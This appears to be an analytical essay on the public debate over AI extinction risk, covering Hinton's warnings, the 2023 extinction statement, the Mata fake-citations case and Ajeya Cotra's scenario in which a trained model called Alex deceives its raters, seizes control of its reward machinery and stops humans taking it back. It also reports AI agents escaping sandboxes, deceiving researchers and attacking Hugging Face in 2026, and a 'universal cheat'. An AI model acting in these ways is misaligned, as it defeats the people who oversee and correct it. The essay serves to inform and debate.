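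Newton admitted that the post made little impression on him at first, which he blamed on the bubble he lives in. Researchers had left Anthropic over safety before, including one who quit in February to study poetry and drew only a little attention. Then Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic and was staying there, wrote that Coxon was right. Hubinger put the chance that AI kills everyone within ten years above 10 percent and said the company did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any person. His reply drew another 41 million views, although he had been saying similar things in public since at least 2022.

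The arguments had changed less than the audience had. Newton attributed this to AI having "felt less serious" in earlier years. By September 2026, Anthropic was a $965 billion company preparing to go public. Its models had broken out of their sandboxes, the closed environments where developers test them, and compromised at least three organizations. In July, agents built by OpenAI had attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar had introduced a bill to ban superintelligence, and Senator Josh Hawley had opened an investigation into the attack.

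In 2023, by contrast, Hinton's warning drew attention mostly because of his reputation. The Associated Press' *‘Godfather of AI’ leaves Google, warns of tech’s dangers* (2023) noted that Elon Musk, Noam Chomsky and Henry Kissinger had been sounding alarms about AI, but that insiders were getting particular attention. Hinton was the best-known insider, and he had little to point to except the models' abilities and his own reasoning. Coxon was almost unknown, but readers could connect his warning to things AI agents had already done. He also accused his employers directly, which Hinton had refused to do, and that surely helped the post to spread.

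Newton's fiancé works at Anthropic, so his account calls for some caution, but it is hardly favorable to the company. He also writes that the mainstream had until then largely dismissed existential risk as a fantasy. If that is right, the warnings of 2023 made the subject familiar but did not convince most people that the risk was real.

### Hinton's position in 2026

Hinton had kept campaigning in the meantime. He signed the extinction statement four weeks after news of his exit, and in 2024 he won the Nobel Prize in Physics. On 16 September 2026 he briefed senators at the Capitol, and told reporters afterwards that Congress might have only a year left to impose safety measures.

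Hinton still makes the argument about subgoals, but he concedes that greater intelligence would remove one danger, the crude misreading of an instruction. *'Godfather of AI' explains how humanity could end* (Ma, 2026) summarizes an interview with The Atlantic in which he imagined asking an AI to reduce carbon dioxide in the atmosphere. A moderately intelligent system might decide to get rid of people, while a really smart one would understand that people wanted less carbon dioxide so that they could live better. But Hinton thinks that even a benevolent superintelligence would often take control to get things done, and that present systems care mainly about whatever goal they have been given. He cited the agents in the Hugging Face attack, which worked together and deceived the researchers.

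At the Hinton Lectures in Toronto in November, he said that being intelligent and "wanting what we want" are two very different things, according to *'Sock puppets'* (Field, 2026). He compared human supervision of a superintelligence to a five-year-old supervising a tough adult. He also believes that AI may already be conscious, according to *Geoffrey Hinton vs. The End of the World* (Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy, 2025), but his case for the danger does not depend on this, because a system can pursue control as a subgoal whether or not it feels anything.

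Hinton wants independent evaluators to test models, roughly as the US Food and Drug Administration checks the safety of medicines. He told The Atlantic that regulation should work like a car's steering wheel, not its brakes. *‘We’re creating alien beings’* (Constantin, 2026) reported that in October he joined 400 scientists in calling for a global body to contain AI. By November he sounded gloomier. *AI ‘godfather’ Geoffrey Hinton* (Booth, 2026) reported his view that humanity might prove to have been better off without AI, and that a large incident, such as a temporary blackout of power or financial systems, could happen that year or the next.

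Later that month he told Kennedy (2026), in *‘Godfather’ of artificial intelligence warns an AI ‘Chernobyl’ is coming*, that there was a "significant chance" of AI exterminating humanity, though people could still do a lot to prevent it. Kennedy places Hinton firmly among those who want to slow development down, which is hard to reconcile with the steering wheel metaphor. In 2023 Hinton cited the race with China as a reason nobody would pause, but he now doubts that it is a good enough reason for Anthropic to carry on.

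## The extinction statement and the dispute over how seriously to take it

On 26 May 2023, four days before the extinction statement, Ajeya Cotra of Open Philanthropy explained on Hard Fork how AI could lead to catastrophe. The New York Times' reading list for the episode, *The Surgeon General's Social Media Warning + A.I.'s Existential Risks*, included her research on the dangers of AI "unless countermeasures are taken", evidently a long report from 2022. Hinton had argued that a system able to set its own subgoals might seek control. Cotra's report describes how ordinary training could produce such a system.

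### From good ratings to a takeover

In *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI* (2022), Cotra argues that AI is more likely than not to take over if three assumptions hold. First, companies race to build the most powerful models they can and don't stop before those models could defeat humanity. Second, existing training methods keep working as models grow, until the models can do frontier science on their own. Third, companies work hard on everyday safety but take only the most obvious precautions against a takeover. Cotra wanted to establish what would happen without a special effort to prevent a takeover, so that people could see what that effort had to achieve. She did not claim that companies would really be so reckless.

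In her story, a company called Magma trains a model called Alex. Alex first learns to predict text and video, then to imitate what a person would do at a computer. After that it practices on a huge variety of tasks, from math puzzles to business advice, and people or automated systems rate the results. Each rating becomes a numerical reward, and training adjusts the model to earn higher rewards. Because the tasks are varied and difficult, Alex gets good at making long-term plans, which is what Magma wants from an automated scientist.

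Alex also comes to understand its own situation. It works with people all day, reads about machine learning and helps to write training software, so Cotra thinks it would be about as obvious to Alex that it is a model in training as that dropped objects fall. Alex would be more like a college student who knows exactly how a professor's politics affect the grading than like a dog that knows it is safer to steal food when nobody is looking.

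This matters because when raters believe something false, an honest answer earns less reward than the one they want to hear. Cotra imagines the Catholic Church training Alex in the 1400s, when the model would have earned more reward by keeping quiet about the Earth going around the Sun. A model that understands its raters can behave well when that earns more reward and deceive them when deception does, which Cotra calls "playing the training game". Magma can add tests and punish every deception it discovers. But as long as some deceptions go unnoticed and earn more reward, training still favors a model that looks for chances to deceive.

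In the lab this might amount to flattery and white lies, which Cotra accepts would not threaten anyone's existence. The danger grows when Magma releases hundreds of thousands of copies of Alex, or more, to do research. They design better chips and software, which allow Magma to run more and better copies, until the human supervisors are like someone from 1700 watching a sped-up film of the next three centuries. The supervisors can now reward only crude signs of success, such as rising profits. Eventually Alex could get more reward by seizing the machinery that records its rewards, and it would have to stop people from taking it back. If Alex has some other goal, freedom from human control would probably help with that too. Punishing a failed attempt might only teach it to wait for a better opportunity.

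Some researchers told Cotra that honesty might be a simpler strategy to learn than deception, so a model would stay honest even where honesty scored slightly lower. She thought it rash to rely on a training process being strong enough to create an automated scientist but weak in just the way people would want. That is a good answer, but it does not cover models with modest or short-term aims, which would have little to gain from a takeover however well they understood their situation. Her claim that most other motives also lead to a takeover therefore holds only if those motives are ambitious. According to Cotra, METR, the AI evaluation organization where she now works, and Redwood Research found in 2026 that agents in the Hugging Face attack had developed a "universal cheat". This fits her prediction that trained models will exploit gaps between the score and the task.

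Cotra has also written about a future in which people lose control without a coup. She introduced her blog, Planned Obsolescence, as an attempt to think ahead to a time when AI makes all the most important decisions, which she calls the "obsolescence regime". An army with human strategists would lose to one with AI strategists, and a company run by people would lose business to one run by AI. Each would therefore hand over its decisions, even if everybody involved would rather not. David Duvenaud, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto, made a related argument in a 2025 interview with Rob Wiblin of 80,000 Hours. He thinks people could lose their economic usefulness, and then their political influence, even if every AI system does exactly what it is told, so solving alignment might not be enough to prevent this.

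### Twenty-two words

The extinction statement's signatories wrote that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside pandemics and nuclear war. They did not say how things might go wrong, how likely extinction was, when it might happen or what anyone should do about it.

More than 350 executives, researchers and engineers signed the statement, according to Roose, who reported the story for the Times. They included the heads of three leading labs, Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis and Dario Amodei, along with Hinton and Bengio. Yann LeCun of Meta, who shared the Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, did not sign. Meta's other leaders did not sign either, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023). The center confirmed signatures by email or personal contact, and so avoided the false names that had embarrassed the organizers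 of the pause letter.

Two former Hard Fork guests, Kevin Scott of Microsoft and Emad Mostaque of Stability AI, also signed the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk*. So did the environmental writer Bill McKibben, several Chinese professors and Bill Gates. Gates had seen little sense in a pause, and Altman had also criticized the pause letter, but they could sign the new statement because it included no call to stop anything.

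Dan Hendrycks, the center's director, had planned it that way. He told Roose that he did not want to push for a menu of 30 interventions, because that "dilutes the message". He hoped to unite experts who disagreed about the particular risks and the remedies. He also described the statement as a "coming-out" for industry leaders who had voiced their fears only in private. The center said on its website that it wanted people who took the most severe risks seriously to know how many others did too. It first showed the text to a few prominent experts, including Hinton. The text then spread to the labs, where some employees signed it. Hendrycks gave another reason in *Tech world warns risk of extinction from AI*, a report by the Australian broadcaster ABC, saying that the public "deserves to know what the stakes are".

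After 30 May, the statement made it hard to claim that only a few eccentrics worried about extinction. But signing it required almost nothing of a lab, which could agree that the risk was a global priority and carry on with its plans for the next model.

### Could a chatbot that invents court cases be dangerous?

Hard Fork discussed the statement on 2 June in an episode that also covered Nvidia's trillion-dollar valuation and listeners' questions. The New York Times' summary of the episode, *A.I.'s Inner Conflict + Nvidia Joins the Trillion-Dollar Club + Hard Questions*, mentions the statement alongside a story about a lawyer who had used ChatGPT to write a brief full of made-up cases. The summary includes the question "But will A.I. ever be good enough to pose such a threat?" but not the hosts' answer.

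The lawyer's client, Roberto Mata, said that a metal serving cart had hit his knee on an Avianca flight to New York. Avianca argued that he had sued too late. Steven Schwartz, who usually practiced in state court, asked ChatGPT for helpful precedents, and his colleague Peter LoDuca signed the brief without checking any of them. They filed it on 1 March 2023. Schwartz had therefore used ChatGPT months before the extinction statement, although the episode description puts this only a few days before it. He confessed at the end of May.

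Two weeks after the filing, Avianca's lawyers reported that they could not find most of the cases. In April the judge, P. Kevin Castel, ordered LoDuca to produce copies, and LoDuca submitted excerpts that ChatGPT had also written. Castel (2023) wrote in *Opinion and Order on Sanctions* that the excerpts looked superficially like real decisions, but that the legal analysis in one was "gibberish". That case began with a claim over a man's death, switched to a passenger who had missed a flight because of overbooking, and cited other cases that did not exist. Schwartz, who had looked for the full decision and failed to find it, told the judge, "I just never thought it could be made up."

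Hard Fork discussed the story six days before the hearing. Two days before the episode, Hinshaw's alert *New York Lawyer Who Cited Non-Existent Cases Generated by ChatGPT* (2023) reported that the court considered the circumstance unprecedented. On 22 June Castel sanctioned both lawyers and their firm because they had stood by the fake cases and misled the court. He saw nothing inherently improper in using a reliable AI tool, and wrote that matters would have looked quite different if the lawyers had told the truth in March or April.

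Errors like these are good evidence that the ChatGPT of early 2023, which could not keep a plaintiff's story straight for a few pages, could not have carried out a secret plan over several months. Cotra would have agreed, since she had written that the models of 2022 lacked the creativity and situational awareness to play the training game. But the question was whether AI would ever be capable of such a plan, and one model's mistakes are much weaker evidence about its successors.

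Cotra makes this point with an analogy she calls deliberately extreme. Some aliens learn that a human spaceship will land on their planet in ten years, and they wonder whether the crew will conquer them. They have mice to experiment on, but a mouse's failure at an alien puzzle should not reassure them much about people. If today's models are similarly poor evidence about powerful ones, then their bad behavior, including Sydney's, is also weak evidence for Cotra's own side. She largely accepts this and relies on the theoretical argument, which makes her view difficult to test. She expected both sides to cite the same observations for years, with worried people treating each strange behavior as a warning sign and optimists pointing out how easily developers had corrected it.

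The errors AI made in 2023 turned out to be a bad guide to how capable it would become. By October 2026, Newton and Roose could write about software solving in an afternoon mathematical problems that had been open for decades. This weakens the argument that a technology so clumsy could never become powerful, though it does not show that AI will try to take over.

A better version of the argument is about speed. *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, a discussion between Cotra and Arvind Narayanan, begins with Narayanan's view that the outside world slows AI down. Developers have to let a system fail under real conditions before they can fix it, and people may not want to be the test subjects. On this view, every public embarrassment makes institutions more careful and gives them time to adapt. The Mata case partly supports this, since the court caught the fake cases and punished the people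 responsible. But Schwartz was a willing test subject. He gave the work to a system he did not understand, trusted its answer even though his own search had failed, and kept trusting it after a judge asked questions. Although the system was incompetent, he showed the same habit of deferring to machines that the obsolescence regime depends on.

### Present harms, publicity and the missing explanation

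Other critics complained, as some had in the dispute over the pause letter, that talk of catastrophe distracts from present harms. Emily Bender compared the warning to a villain's disguise in *Scooby-Doo*. In a tweet quoted by the Columbia Journalism Review, she accused "AI bros" of shouting about a monster to distract people from data theft, wasted energy, bias and polluted information, and she wanted the public to pull off the mask.

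The center had anticipated the complaint. It wrote in its press release that addressing the harms people already felt was crucial, and Hendrycks listed misinformation and malicious use among the immediate risks. But the widely quoted 22-word statement included none of this, so Bender had reason to complain about the emphasis. John Mecklin, editor of the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, which alumni of the atomic bomb project founded in 1945, gave a more practical reply, telling the review that the warnings would be useful if they led governments to start managing AI of every kind.

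Cotra's report suggests why work on present harms cannot replace work on catastrophe. She expects ordinary methods to remove prejudiced speech, encouragement of self-harm and serious mistakes, because people can see these faults and train against them. But a model that plays the training game would pass the same tests. A company could then sell it in good faith, and everyday safety work would have made a dangerous product look ready for the market. This is a reason to do other safety work alongside the everyday kind. Whether public attention to one danger reduces attention to the other is a political question, and neither Bender's tweet nor the press release offered evidence on it.

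Some critics also saw the statement as advertising, as Bender had seen the pause letter, and thought it made the executives who signed look responsible. The theory fits Altman, who was calling for regulation while selling ChatGPT, better than it fits Hinton, who had given up his job, or the academics with no product to promote. Meta also had AI to advertise, but its leaders did not sign. If Hendrycks, who was not a disinterested source, was right that industry leaders had expressed the same fears in private, they did not invent them for publicity, though they could still have welcomed it.

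The complaint about the missing explanation was the fairest. Roose noted in his report that researchers who foresaw huge disruption sometimes stopped short of explaining how it would happen. Cotra's work offered at least one detailed explanation, and Hard Fork had given its listeners the link a few days earlier. But the signatories had not endorsed her account or any other, which helped Hendrycks bring them together and left skeptics with nothing specific to refute.

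### Why people who fear AI build it

Roose found it unusual that industry leaders were warning about a technology that many of them were "furiously racing" to build. The Columbia Journalism Review asked Mecklin whether they were so different from the scientists who founded his magazine after working on the atomic bomb. He saw no great contradiction. But those scientists founded the magazine after the bomb was built, while the heads of the AI labs were still trying to build the technology they feared.

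The question is particularly hard for Amodei, whom Roose and Newton interviewed on Hard Fork on 21 July 2023. He had left OpenAI to start Anthropic, which presents itself as focused on safety but competes to build the most capable models. Anthropic argues publicly that if powerful AI is coming anyway, it is better to have cautious developers at the frontier than to leave it to others. Cotra's report describes the same pressure from the outside. She expected that if enormously powerful AI was possible, someone, "perhaps an authoritarian government", would race to build it and everyone else would feel some need to get there first.

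Every cautious lab that joins the race gives the others another competitor to beat, so the case for joining depends on what the lab does with its lead. By 2025 every major AI company planned to use AI to make more advanced AI safe, according to Rob Wiblin's interview with Cotra. She did not dismiss the idea, since police use cars to catch criminals who use cars. But she thought there might be a year or less between AI taking over AI research and the arrival of an uncontrollable superintelligence. In that time companies would have to move a great deal of AI labor from making models smarter to making them safe, just when the pressure to compete was greatest, and none had committed to moving a particular share of it.

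### AI realism and its critics

Roose and Newton gave their fullest account of their position in October 2026, when they launched Machine Gods. In *Introducing Machine Gods* (Newton and Roose, 2026), they call it "AI realism" and place it between two camps. On one side are skeptics such as Bender and Gary Marcus, who think large language models are too flawed to get anywhere near superintelligence. On the other are accelerationists, above all the Republicans close to the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, who want the government to spread AI as fast as possible. In between are hundreds of millions of people trying to work out what the week's news means for them.

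The hosts promise to take warnings of catastrophe seriously because the people behind them "have been right about a lot of things for a long time". They admit to "doomer moments" over the previous four years but say they have "always resisted being doomer *journalists*". They write that journalism that leaves room only for panic makes people, including themselves, feel hopeless. So they also want to ask what could go right, and they believe neither dystopia nor utopia is inevitable.

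This is a sensible way to run a show about a technology that solves some problems and causes others, but it gives a lopsided picture of the argument over extinction. Neither of the two camps treats extinction as a pressing danger, and the hosts leave out people at the other extreme, such as those who agree with the title of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Taking the warnings seriously looks like the middle position partly because of that omission. The hosts' reason for resisting doom also concerns how coverage makes people feel, which has no bearing on the size of the risk. The people giving the warnings earned their record by predicting rapid progress and misbehaving agents, which is a reason to listen to them about extinction, but extinction is a much bigger claim.

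Some critics reject the premise and regard existential risk as a story told by a movement. Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres trace both the race to build artificial general intelligence and the fear of it to a family of ideologies that includes effective altruism, which tries to work out how to do the most good. The fear is indeed connected to effective altruism. Cotra, who guided the hosts through existential risk in May 2023, came from inside the movement, as she worked at Open Philanthropy, which had close ties to it. She told Wiblin that a healthy version of effective altruism works like an "engine that incubates cause areas" before they are respectable.

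Listeners should know who funded an idea and why journalists heard about it, but that history cannot show that the idea is wrong. Newton and Roose apply a similar test to their opponents when they suggest that skeptical academics may be defending their own research programs and that investors are protecting their portfolios. The hosts have interests too, including their new company and Newton's tie to Anthropic. Cotra offered a more useful challenge at the end of her report, where she wrote that somebody pointing out a flaw in the argument would do more to change her mind than any experiment. A critic can point out such a flaw without sharing her movement's values.
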